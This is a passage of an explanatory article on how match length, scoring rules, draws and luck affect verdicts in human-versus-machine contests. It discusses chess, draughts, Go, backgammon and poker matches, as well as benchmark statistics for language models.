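# How contest format and scoring rules bias human-versus-machine verdicts

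## What does it mean to say that a machine beat the humans?

Human-versus-machine contests are public competitions in which computer programs and people play the same games, answer the same questions or predict the same events. They grew out of the earliest artificial intelligence (AI) research, which produced programs that played draughts and noughts and crosses. Since then, machines have played champions at chess, the board game Go, poker and television quizzes. More recently, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have competed in forecasting tournaments and been tested on professional examinations. A contest usually ends with a verdict, which is a public statement of who won or whether the machine is better than the humans.

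The verdict depends partly on how well the two sides play and partly on choices the organisers made beforehand about how many games to hold, whom to invite, which tools to allow and how to add up the points. Those choices sometimes help machines and sometimes help people, and a different set of reasonable choices can produce a different winner from the same players.

### Why people hold these contests

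Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* gives several reasons why researchers chose games. People take good play as a sign of intelligence, some of the skills games require (planning, reasoning under uncertainty) matter in ordinary life, and the rules are easy to program. Games also leave out a great deal. A short tutorial can cover everything about a game except how to play it well, which is not true of most work.

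The appeal to sponsors and the press has a history. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace how machine learning became a sport, meaning a field where participants compete for recognition under standard rules and objectives. They start around 1960, when two researchers at Bell Labs collected handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and ran other teams' character-recognition methods on them. One method's accuracy was 19.6%, far below the 78.4% its inventors had reported, and the gap showed the value of a common test.

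In the 1970s, after a run of oversold projects, American funders lost faith in AI. The defence research agency DARPA resumed funding AI in 1986 through a scheme built on fixed tasks and numerical targets. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. Funders no longer had to rely on engineers' own claims, and people with no technical training could follow a score. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its recommendations 10% more accurate. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and they could follow the results on a public leaderboard. Netflix paid the winners in 2009 but never used their system, because it combined 104 algorithms and the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

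Orr and Kang are harsher about human examinations, which they regard as a "technological spectacle" that helps companies market their models. They cite a headline announcing that OpenAI's GPT-4 had beaten 90% of humans in the world's toughest exam. Even if they are wrong about the companies' motives, it is unclear how strong a claim such a headline makes.

### Three claims behind one headline

"Machine beats humans" can mean any of these:

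1. This machine won this event.
2. This machine is stronger than these people under these conditions.
3. Machines are better than people at this activity.

Anyone with the rules and the final score can check that a machine won an event. Winning is a real but narrow achievement, since somebody finishes first in every competition, however weak the field. For that reason the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, whose principles for AI prizes Cohn summarises, wants prizes to set an absolute standard rather than simply reward the best entrant.

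To say that the machine is stronger than the people it faced is to predict that it would come out ahead if the same sides met repeatedly on the same terms. One final score may be poor evidence for that. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) examined how often the evidence is too weak when AI models compete with each other. Oh compared the top models on ten public leaderboards in pairs and applied three lenient checks to the model with the better average. The checks were whether its lead was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead after the removal of any fifth of them. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. On a test covering 57 school and professional subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where people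 most want to name a winner.

The claim that machines are better than people at an activity is broader still, because it also covers people, machines and questions that were not part of the contest. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes a similar distinction for language models, between accuracy on a test's fixed questions and accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider set is more uncertain, and two models can differ clearly on the test without differing clearly across that set.

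"Better than people" also needs a definition. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) defines a super-human system as one that performs better than most humans, and a strong super-human system as one that performs better than all of them. Usage is looser for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says models are called "superhuman" there when they exceed average human accuracy. A machine can do that without beating most people. If five people score 95, 95, 95, 95 and 20, their average is 80, so a machine that scores 85 beats the average but loses to four of the five.

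*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers tend to call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, passes a human baseline. But often there is no such baseline. In the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 146 papers on language-model benchmarks presented human results on the task and 305 did not.

### Strength, format and points

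A player's *strength* is the average result they would get over endless repetitions under stated conditions. A player who would win 55% of games against a given opponent in the long run has a strength of 55% against that opponent. Nobody observes strength directly. Spectators see a performance in one *format*, or contest structure, such as two players, six games, alternating colours, two hours each and no outside help. Many of these games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain always equals the others' combined losses. If one poker player finishes 300 chips ahead, the others are 300 chips behind in total.

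A *scoring rule* turns a performance into points. In chess, a win earns one point and a draw earns half a point, so a win and a loss are worth the same as two draws. In football, a win earns three points and a draw earns one, so a win and a loss are worth three points and two draws are worth two.

*Aggregation* then combines many scores into one. Suppose a machine scores 100, 95 and 9 on three tasks and a person scores 72, 70 and 68. The person has the higher average, 70 to 68, but the machine won two of the three tasks. Hernández-Orallo describes three common ways to aggregate scores: taking the average, the best or the worst. Here the machine has the higher best score, 100 to 72, but a much lower worst score, 9 to 68. He also warns that a task with marks up to 10,000 will outweigh a task with marks up to 1 unless someone rescales them.

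The *standard error* is the typical difference, due to chance, between the share of games a player wins and their true win rate. For games that end in a win or a loss, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of games won and n is the number of games. A player who wins 55 games out of 100 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The *confidence interval* is the range of true win rates that are plausible given the results. At the usual 95% level, it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed win rate, which here gives 45% to 65%. Since that range includes 50%, the two players could be equally strong.

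The 95% means that if one could repeat the whole contest many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true strength. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that when there are few results, intervals from the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contain it less often than that. For a 5–0 sweep, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the winner could never lose a game. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 57% to 100% for the same sweep.

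### Noise and bias

Noise and bias can both make a result misrepresent true strength. Language Log's *Noise and bias* quotes an example from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book on the subject, in which one team at a shooting range misses systematically in the same direction (bias) and another team's shots scatter widely (noise). In a contest, noise is the luck of a particular day, which can help either side and matters less as more games are played, while bias pushes the result the same way every time.

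In an invented example, a human and a machine are equally skilled, so the machine should win about half the games in a fair format. A lopsided format gives it a standing advantage, such as always moving first, that adds five wins per hundred games. The table gives the 95% interval around the expected result in each format.

| Games played | Fair format | Lopsided format |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% | 33% to 77% |
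| 100 | 40% to 60% | 45% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 52% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 49% to 51% | 54% to 56% |

After 100 games in the lopsided format, a careful observer would still call the match undecided. After 1,000, the confidence interval excludes the true value of 50%, and the observer wrongly concludes, with statistical support, that the machine is stronger. The extra games reduce the standard error but not the bias. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the standard error squared, so with a bias of 5 points, the typical error is about 7 points after 100 games and just over 5 after 10,000, and it never falls below 5. A structural artifact is the part of a verdict that comes from the design of the contest rather than the players' strength.

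Pollsters know that a very large sample can still give a misleading result if it is biased. *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* examines reports from about 2.3 million Americans, some 1% of eligible voters, on whether they would vote for Donald Trump. Willingness to answer was very slightly correlated with the vote, which was enough to make the 2.3 million answers no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The textbook standard error for 2.3 million answers is some 75 times smaller than for 400, so anyone who relied on it would have been far too confident. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar problem in surveys of vaccination in India in 2021. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with about 2,700 respondents.

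Tests of language models can also give an advantage to whichever side goes first. In many of them, one model reads two answers and picks the better one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge sees its answer first than when the judge sees it second. That is 1.23 times the median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind. Asking ten times as many questions in the same order would not reduce the advantage. The remedy for a bias is nearly always a change of design, and here showing the judge every pair in both orders balances out the advantage, much as chess organisers have the players alternate colours.

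A judge's tastes are harder to balance. If a judge overrates long-winded answers, the error persists at any sample size, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) sets out formally. Anand measured the effect for judges who give each answer a mark. With a single judge, reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) can rise only as far as

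σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ),

where σ²ₛ is the variance due to real differences between the systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance due to the judge's particular liking for some systems over others. The number of questions does not appear in the formula. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversational questions, two judges with 30 questions each did as well as one judge with 77 when the target was a reliability of 0.75. At a target of 0.80, no number of questions was enough for one judge.

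Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on what the organisers repeat. A thousand games against one grandmaster will show very precisely how a machine fares against that grandmaster. If the claim is about grandmasters in general, however, the choice of that one person introduces a fixed error that more games will not reduce. Inviting twenty grandmasters at random turns that error into noise, which shrinks as more are invited, but choosing only retired grandmasters reintroduces a bias. A set of results can therefore be good evidence that a machine is stronger than the people it played and still be poor evidence that machines are better than people.

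### Scores that depend on the field

Opponents matter this much because they are the test in a match. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes evaluation against a fixed set of problems from what he calls peer confrontation, in which systems play each other and each result is relative to the other participants. He treats every opponent in one-against-one play as a separate test item, so each entrant in a field of ten faces a nine-item test, and changing the field changes the test. A machine that beats cautious players 80% of the time and aggressive players 40% of the time would average 71% against seven cautious players and two aggressive ones, but the same machine would average only 49% if those numbers were reversed.

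He reports simulations that show the effect on a larger scale. In one, 2,000 artificial agents each played among 50 teams of competitors. When the experimenters drew the competitors from the eight best agents instead, average rewards fell and the results spread over a wider range, so a weak field may not separate good entrants from very good ones.

Comparing one year's contest with the next is difficult for the same reason. Rating systems such as chess's Elo can link two events only if some players took part in both. Hernández-Orallo suggests keeping old entrants in later editions, but notes that programmers will tune their systems to beat those familiar opponents. Using a standard opponent for everyone invites the same tuning. He also observes that some AI competitions name a winner even though the result feels mostly arbitrary and due to luck, and that organisers do not run statistical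 tests to see whether the winner was significantly better than anyone else. Sports competitions don't usually run such tests either, and few spectators mind because a final only has to decide who wins the cup.

### What stands between strength and verdict

Six design choices account for most of the format's effect on the verdict. The first is length, because chance has more influence on a short match, and famous matches have been short. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. The number of players changes each one's chance of finishing first, which matters when several compete at once, as when IBM's Watson faced two human quiz champions. The choice of opponents determines which abilities are tested, as with the cautious and aggressive players above. Conditions such as clocks, tools, rest and preparation can differ between the two sides, as they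 did in a 2026 Go match. The scoring rule sets the value of a draw, a narrow win or a bold guess, and the aggregation method determines whether one disastrous task can cancel two excellent ones.

Length is the only one of the six that organisers can correct simply by playing longer. A longer match reduces the noise but does not remove any bias introduced by the other five.

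## How long must a match be before its winner means anything?

A player who wins 60% of games against an opponent is clearly the stronger of the two, and will still lose a short match quite often. In a best-of-three, the stronger player can win the first two games, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, or split the first two and win the third, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 29% of the time. The total is 65%, little better than the 60% chance in a single game. For a match that ends when someone reaches k wins, the same counting gives

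P = Σ C(k − 1 + i, i) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1,

where p is the stronger player's chance in each game, i is the number of games that player loses along the way, and C(k − 1 + i, i) counts the orders in which those losses can fall. The table gives the stronger player's chance of winning the match for three values of p.

| Match length | Wins 55% of games | Wins 60% of games | Wins 80% of games |
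|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| Best of 3 | 57% | 65% | 90% |
| Best of 5 | 59% | 68% | 94% |
| Best of 7 | 61% | 71% | 97% |
| Best of 25 | 69% | 85% | over 99% |
| Best of 101 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one game has no effect on the next. People tire, lose heart and study their opponents between games, so the formula is only a guide for real matches.

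### Picking the right winner and being sure of it

A player with a 60% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-101 match 98% of the time, but someone who sees only the final score doesn't know that chance. Two equal players could easily finish 51–48, so an observer needs a margin that equal players would rarely reach before concluding that one player is better.

Statisticians plan for this with two numbers. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often the test would wrongly find a difference between equal players. The power, usually 80%, is how often it would find a real difference of the size in question. To tell a 60% player from a 50% player on those terms takes

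n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194 games.

1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and 0.1 is the gap between the two win rates. A player would have to win at least 111 of the 194 games to pass. Playing 194 games would take more than thirty matches of the length Kasparov played against Deep Blue.

The number of games needed depends heavily on the gap in skill between the players. A player who wins 70% of games needs about 47 games to show that they are better, and one who wins 55% needs about 780, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number required. Gaps between top players are often small. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) calls a 60% edge in backgammon "quite extreme". Poker involves so much luck that researchers have run matches of 80,000 hands or more. Similar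 arithmetic determines how many tasks a test against a panel of experts should contain.

### What draws do

Many games of chess and draughts (checkers) end in draws. Draws can make a match more or less informative, depending on which results they replace. The table compares three invented pairs of players over six games, with a draw worth half a point. The last column gives the approximate number of games needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the players at the 5% significance level.

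| Stronger player's wins, draws and losses per 100 games | Wins the match | Ties | Loses | Games for a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 40 | 54% | 28% | 18% | 194 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 53% | 21% | 26% | 390 |
| 35, 50, 15 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 96 |

In the middle row, half of each player's wins have become draws. The players still divide the decisive games 60–40, but half of all games are drawn, so the match must be twice as long as in the top row. In the bottom row, equal numbers of wins and losses have become draws. The stronger player still scores 60% of the points, but results vary less from game to game, so the match needs only half as many games as in the top row.

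Draws also leave matches without a winner. Anbarci and Ismail, in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, count nine ties in fifty world chess championship matches, with 42% of matches tied over the past two decades. All twelve regular games of the 2018 match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were draws. The organisers then turned to rapid games, which give players much less time, and Carlsen won 3–0. He had offered a draw from a better position in the twelfth game because he was much stronger at rapid chess. Skill at rapid chess therefore decided the title, and the prospect of the tie-break had already affected how Carlsen played the regular games.

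The longest of the famous human-machine matches was nearly all draws. In August 1992, Chinook, a draughts program from the University of Alberta, played the world champion Marion Tinsley in London. Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950, won the best-of-40 match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, according to Chinook's developers (Schaeffer, Treloar and colleagues, 1993).

One of Tinsley's four wins came from a computer failure. According to The Independent, Chinook froze during the 18th game, and its team had to resign because they could not restart it in time. The position was a draw. *A Checkered Career* (Sports Illustrated, 1992) reports that Tinsley then won the 25th game, drew the next thirteen and won the 39th. If the 18th game had counted as a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have been level after 38 games.

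Tinsley scored 52.6% of the points, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 59%, which is fairly narrow because draws add little variance to the score. The match is therefore good evidence that the two were close, but only six games had a winner, so it is poor evidence about which was better. Two equal players would split six decisive games 4–2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time. At the same rate of draws, collecting 194 decisive games would take more than 1,200 games.

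The 1994 rematch in Boston settled even less. Schaeffer (2019) recalls that 20 games were planned, but Tinsley resigned the match and the title after six draws. He was ill, and doctors diagnosed cancer a week later. Chinook became the first program to win a human world championship in any game, though it had not won a game in the match. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, observes that both sides got their wish, since Chinook had the title and Tinsley had never lost a match to it over the board. In 1995 Chinook defended the title against Don Lafferty, another leading player, with one win and 31 draws. One side has to win a single decisive game, so that result alone is no evidence of which side was stronger.

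### Deep Blue's half-point

Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, with three wins, one loss and two draws. In May 1997 he lost the rematch 3½–2½, with one win, two losses and three draws. IBM's account, *Deep Blue*, calls the second result a "resounding victory", and much of the press treated it as a turning point for humanity. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) surveyed the coverage and found one magazine report titled "Be Afraid".

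Kasparov lost the 1997 match to Deep Blue by one point in six games. Two equal players who draw half their games, as these two did, will produce a winner in 77% of six-game matches. Kasparov's errors make the result look even more fragile. In the second game he resigned a position that he could have drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. If he had drawn that game and nothing else had changed, the match would have finished 3–3. In the sixth game he blundered on his seventh move, probably by playing two familiar moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves.

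Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, asked whether the match proved that one computer was now better than the best human and answered "No, at least not yet". They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. Deep Blue's supporters could reply that failing to convert chances is part of being weaker, and an opponent that never gets flustered does have a real advantage. But six games are too few to show whether Kasparov would have kept making such mistakes.

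An obvious way to get more data is to add the two matches together. Over the twelve games Kasparov leads 6½–5½, with four wins to three. The trouble is that he faced two different machines. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe what changed:

- The number of chess chips rose from 216 to 480, and each chip became faster.
- The team redesigned the evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is. It went from about 6,400 features to over 8,000.
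- Some of the new features were direct responses to problems that the team had seen in the 1996 games.

The pooled score estimates the average strength of these two machines, which nobody needs to know. The first match also influenced the second, so the twelve games are not independent. Kasparov had changed too. His rating was at an all-time high before the rematch, but he prepared for a weaker program than the one he met and chose openings he rarely played. He was learning even during the 1996 match, in which he lost the first game and then won three of the next five. Pooling would make sense only for judging how Kasparov fared against IBM's whole project, and even then a one-point lead over twelve games would not settle the question.

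Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM retired the machine. Ten games would have been only a modest improvement, since the table above suggests that at least 96 are needed for a 60% scorer. The next two matches between a computer and a world champion both ended in ties, according to the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion*. Chess programs later became far stronger than any human, so anyone who concluded in 1997 that machines had overtaken people was only somewhat early, but the evidence for that conclusion came from later programs and many more games.

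### AlphaGo, and when three games are enough

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played professionals several times between 2015 and 2017. Its record shows how the same score in a short match can be weak evidence on one occasion and adequate on another.

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes two sets of five games. In the formal games, held in the mornings, each side had an hour, followed by three 30-second overtime periods. The informal afternoon games had only the overtime periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the result that made the headlines, and the informal games 3–2.

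Fan may have done better in the afternoon games because both sides had to hurry, but ten games are too few to show it. Two losses can be spread over ten games in 45 ways, and in 10 of those both fall in the afternoon, so chance alone would produce this pattern 22% of the time. There is also little reason to treat 5–0 as AlphaGo's true level and 3–2 as an exception. Across all ten games, AlphaGo won 80%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 97%.

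In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1. The "exact" 95% confidence interval for its win rate against him, calculated directly from the binomial formula, runs from roughly 28% to 99.5%. A player who wins 28% of games has a 2.5% chance of winning at least four out of five, and a player who wins 99.5% has a 2.5% chance of losing at least one. The exact method gives wide intervals by design, and the Wilson interval is narrower, at 38% to 96%. Both intervals include 50%, and an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time.

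The organisers decided that all five games would be played whoever was leading, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) explained during the match. This improved the evidence, because Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo had settled the match by winning the first three. An ordinary best-of-five match would have ended at 3–0, and the public would never have seen the program lose to him.

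DeepMind had a much larger sample of games against other Go programs. Running on a single computer, AlphaGo had won all but one of 500, according to Wikipedia. That is enough to estimate its win rate against those programs to within about a percentage point, but it shows very little about how AlphaGo would do against Lee, who was far better than any of them.

Strong evidence that AlphaGo was better than top professionals came around the turn of 2017, when a newer version played them online under the names Magister and Master. It won all 60 games, which puts the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate at 94%. Fortune (2017) reported that the world number one, Ke Jie, was among the players it beat. In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie in a formal match and won 3–0.

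Taken alone, AlphaGo's three straight wins are hardly better evidence than its 4–1 win against Lee, since the interval for its win rate still runs from 29% to 100%. But few people were still in doubt by then. Suppose AlphaGo was either equal to the best professionals or able to beat them 95% of the time. Three straight wins are about 7 times as likely in the second case as in the first, since (0.95/0.5)³ ≈ 7, and sixty straight wins are about 50 quadrillion times as likely.

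The online games had been fast, so a top player with hours to think might have done much better. Three games were enough to test for a large change, because if the slower clock had made the two sides equal, Ke Jie would have had a seven in eight chance of winning at least one. A short match usually picks the right winner when the gap is large (a player who wins 95% of games wins 99% of best-of-three matches), but spectators need other evidence to know that the gap is large.

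### Dice

Backgammon adds another source of noise, because players roll dice before every move. They can also double the stakes during a game, so one lucky game may be worth several points.

On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the new world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 on points. The match lasted only five games, of which BKG won four, so the score makes the win look more lopsided than it was. Berliner called it the first defeat of a world champion by a machine in a recognised intellectual activity, and then criticised his own program's play.

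Berliner concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player" and had made no serious errors. BKG made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad, most of them in positions where they could do little harm. It also wrongly accepted a double in the third game and escaped through a lucky finish. Berliner then had BKG choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa had had a choice. It chose Villa's move 51 times. Of the 29 disagreements, Berliner judged the program's move clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and he left the other 21 for stronger players to judge. Villa may not have taken the match seriously at first, since his opponent appeared as a remote-controlled robot that rolled about and bumped into things.

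The dice also "favored the program", Berliner told Bishop in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*. He estimated that a good intermediate player has about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class opponent in a 7-point match, and a considerably smaller chance in a match to 25. Bookmakers in Monte Carlo had come to a similar view. They offered 3 to 2 on the machine and 1 to 2 on Villa, which implies about a 38% chance for the machine after removing their margin, so an upset would be unremarkable. Berliner wanted a longer series, which he wrote would have been much more useful for measuring the program's strength.

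Fourteen years later a much stronger program lost by the smallest possible margin. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives its results against leading players:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
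| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

All 40 games in the last row were against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. He trailed for the whole session and moved ahead only in the final game, so a 39-game match would have ended in a tie or a win for the machine.

Every game is worth at least one point to the winner, so between equal players the typical swing from luck over 40 games is at least √40, or about 6 points, and doubling makes it larger. A one-point margin is well within that range. The results also do not establish that the program improved, because version 2.1 did better than version 1.0 by 0.23 points per game, and the standard error of that difference is at least 0.21.

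The reason to think it did improve comes from analysis of the moves. In a rollout, a computer takes a position, tries each candidate move and plays the game out thousands of times with fresh dice rolls. The move with the best average result counts as correct, and any other move is a mistake as large as the gap between its average and the best one. A match of 40 games contains many hundreds of decisions, so rollouts use far more information than the final score does.

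By this measure TD-Gammon outplayed Robertie. It lost 0.163 points per game through errors in moving the pieces, against his 0.188, and 0.013 through doubling errors, against his 0.081, according to *TD Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki. With average luck, that total difference of 0.093 points per game would have won the program the session by almost 4 points. The weaker side therefore won both Berliner's match and Tesauro's, the program in the first and the human in the second.

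Rollouts are also played by a backgammon program, and if that program misplays some kinds of position, it may overrate a player who makes the same mistakes. Tesauro reports that experts trusted rollouts for most ordinary moves, even from mediocre programs, but trusted them less for doubling, which accounts for most of TD-Gammon's advantage here. Robertie estimated that TD-Gammon was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, but he expected it to be the favourite against anyone in a long session because it never got tired or careless. If he was right, a longer match would have measured the two sides more precisely but also favoured the machine.

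## Can luck be subtracted from the score?

Playing more games reduces the influence of luck on a score. Another approach is to estimate how lucky each side was and adjust the score for it. Researchers developed this approach mainly for poker, where luck affects results so much that two weeks of play may not show who is better.

### The match that humans won and tied

In spring 2015, poker professionals Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. In this two-player form of poker, each player holds two private cards, up to five shared cards appear on the table, and a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack. Each professional played 20,000 hands, for a total of 80,000.

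The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead. Poker players usually express such margins in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and here it was 100 chips, so the professionals won about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Li finished 529,033 chips ahead of Claudico, Polk 213,671 ahead and Kim 70,491 ahead, while Les finished 80,482 behind, according to the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015).

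"Humans won!" Polk said in CBS News' *World's Top Poker Players Prevail Over CMU's Computer*, while the university called the match a "statistical tie". Tuomas Sandholm, who organised the match and directed Claudico's development, described a tie with such strong players as a tremendous achievement. Headlines also differed. Crowe (2015) wrote *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, while Science News ran *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game*. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon's Poker-Playing AI Loses Tournament* (2015) placed Claudico second to last, ahead of Les, but that ranking gives Claudico a score of zero, and its actual total of minus 732,713 chips would have put it last.

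The table shows three ways to count the same match. The last column gives the chance that two equal sides would finish at least this far apart, whichever was ahead.

| Counting by | Result | Chance if the sides were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Humans by 732,713 | 5% to 10% |
| Players | Humans 3–1 | up to 62% |
| Days | Humans 10–3 | 9% |

The figure for chips comes from *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, where Ganzfried (2015) reports that the humans' lead was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. If the test allowed for a lead by either side, as such tests usually do, the lead was between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors, which makes the standard error about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The 95% confidence interval for the humans' advantage then ran from around zero, or slightly below it, to between 18 and 20 big blinds per 100 hands.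 The humans' true advantage could therefore have been anything from nothing to twice what the score suggested.

The organisers had provided for a tie before they lost. Under the match rules, the professionals played as one team and the total chip count decided the winner, but a difference too small to be statistically significant made the match a draw. The verdict therefore depended on the confidence level used, with the humans winning at 90% but only drawing at 95%.

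In the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), Polk said he did not think the organisers would have called the match a tie if the machine had won. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino* reports that he agreed at the closing press conference that the match had been fairly close, but maintained that the humans had the edge. Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico as a doctoral student, was closer to Polk's view than to Sandholm's and called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans".

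Sandholm also argued that the humans' lead of 732,713 chips was small because it was less than half of one percent of the 170 million chips bet. But that percentage doesn't show whether the lead could have been luck. If the match had been ten times as long and the humans had kept winning at the same rate, their lead would have been the same share of the chips bet, but it would have been between five and six standard errors, which is too large to call a tie.

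A failure to show a difference also became a claim about the program's quality. In a conference demonstration later that year, Brown and Sandholm (2015) presented Claudico as the first program to play no-limit hold'em "at a competitive level with the very best humans". The match result was consistent with that claim, but also with a much less flattering one.

### Libratus

In January 2017, Sandholm's group returned to the casino with a new program, Libratus. Kim and Les played again, along with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. After 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus led by 1,766,250 chips, or about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the developers called this lead statistically significant.

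The different verdicts in 2015 and 2017 are consistent with a single standard. If luck was about as strong in both matches, Libratus's lead was more than three standard errors, well beyond the 95% threshold. The larger margin and the extra hands both mattered. If the professionals had kept up their 2015 win rate against Claudico for another 40,000 hands, their lead would have passed the threshold too, so the tie was partly due to the length of the match.

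Libratus's opponents faced a slightly different program each day. Every night an algorithm looked for the weaknesses the professionals had exploited, then patched the three most important. Claudico also changed during its match, when its team stopped it from making very large bets in the final betting round. Each score is therefore an average over several versions of a program, though the versions differed far less than the two Deep Blues did.

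### Playing the same cards twice

Both poker matches used *duplicate play*, in which two humans play the same deals from opposite sides. In 2015 the organisers paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. Claudico played Les with the same cards that Polk held against Claudico.

In an example from Ganzfried, one human holds a pair of aces against the computer's pair of kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, the computer holds the aces and wins $10,000 from the other human, who has the kings. The computer won more with the aces than the human did, so the combined result puts it $5,000 ahead, even though the first hand alone seems to show that the human played better.

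An earlier match shows how much pairing can matter. In 2007, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played Polaris, a set of programs from the University of Alberta, at limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Laak finished $2,670 ahead and Eslami $2,275 behind. Someone who saw only one of these scores might have concluded that Polaris was much weaker than a professional, or much stronger. Each man had held the cards that Polaris held against the other, so the sensible figure was their combined lead of $395. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no significant difference between the teams, and adds that later analysis suggested Polaris may have made slightly better decisions.

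The same reasoning undermines the 3–1 count against Claudico. Les may have lost partly because he had worse cards than Polk, who would then have benefited by the same amount. Only the pair totals are at all protected against this. Polk and Les together finished 133,189 chips ahead, and Kim and Li finished 599,524 ahead, so the humans won 2–0 by pairs. If the two sides were equally good, one of them would still win 2–0 half the time.

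The benefit of duplicate play depends on how closely good luck in one room matches bad luck in the other. If each result has a variance of σ² and the correlation between them is −r, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 − r) / 2.

Luck cancels completely when r = 1, and duplicate play is no better than two ordinary hands when r = 0. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that the gain is modest in practice. A likely reason is that the betting in the two rooms soon diverges. For example, one player might fold after losing 300 chips, while the other stays in and bets all 20,000 on the last card. That card then decides a huge pot in one room and has no effect in the other.

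### How AIVAT removes luck

In 2017, Burch, Schmid and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a method that removes much more luck and does not need a second human. *AIVAT*, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", replaces the chips won in each hand with an estimate that has the same average but varies less.

The method starts with a *value function*, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any situation in the game. Suppose a hand is worth 0 chips on average before the deal, and a player then receives cards worth 8 chips on average. If the player wins 10 chips, the method subtracts the 8 due to good cards and credits the player with 2.

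The adjustment of −8 is a *correction term*, which is the expected value before a random event minus the estimated value after it (here, 0 − 8). Later cards have correction terms too. In the next version of the hand, the player still receives cards worth 8 and wins 10 chips, but the last shared card is also lucky.

| Point in the hand | Value to the player | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
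| Before the deal | 0 | | |
| After the private cards | 8 | +8 | Luck |
| After the early betting | 7 | −1 | Play |
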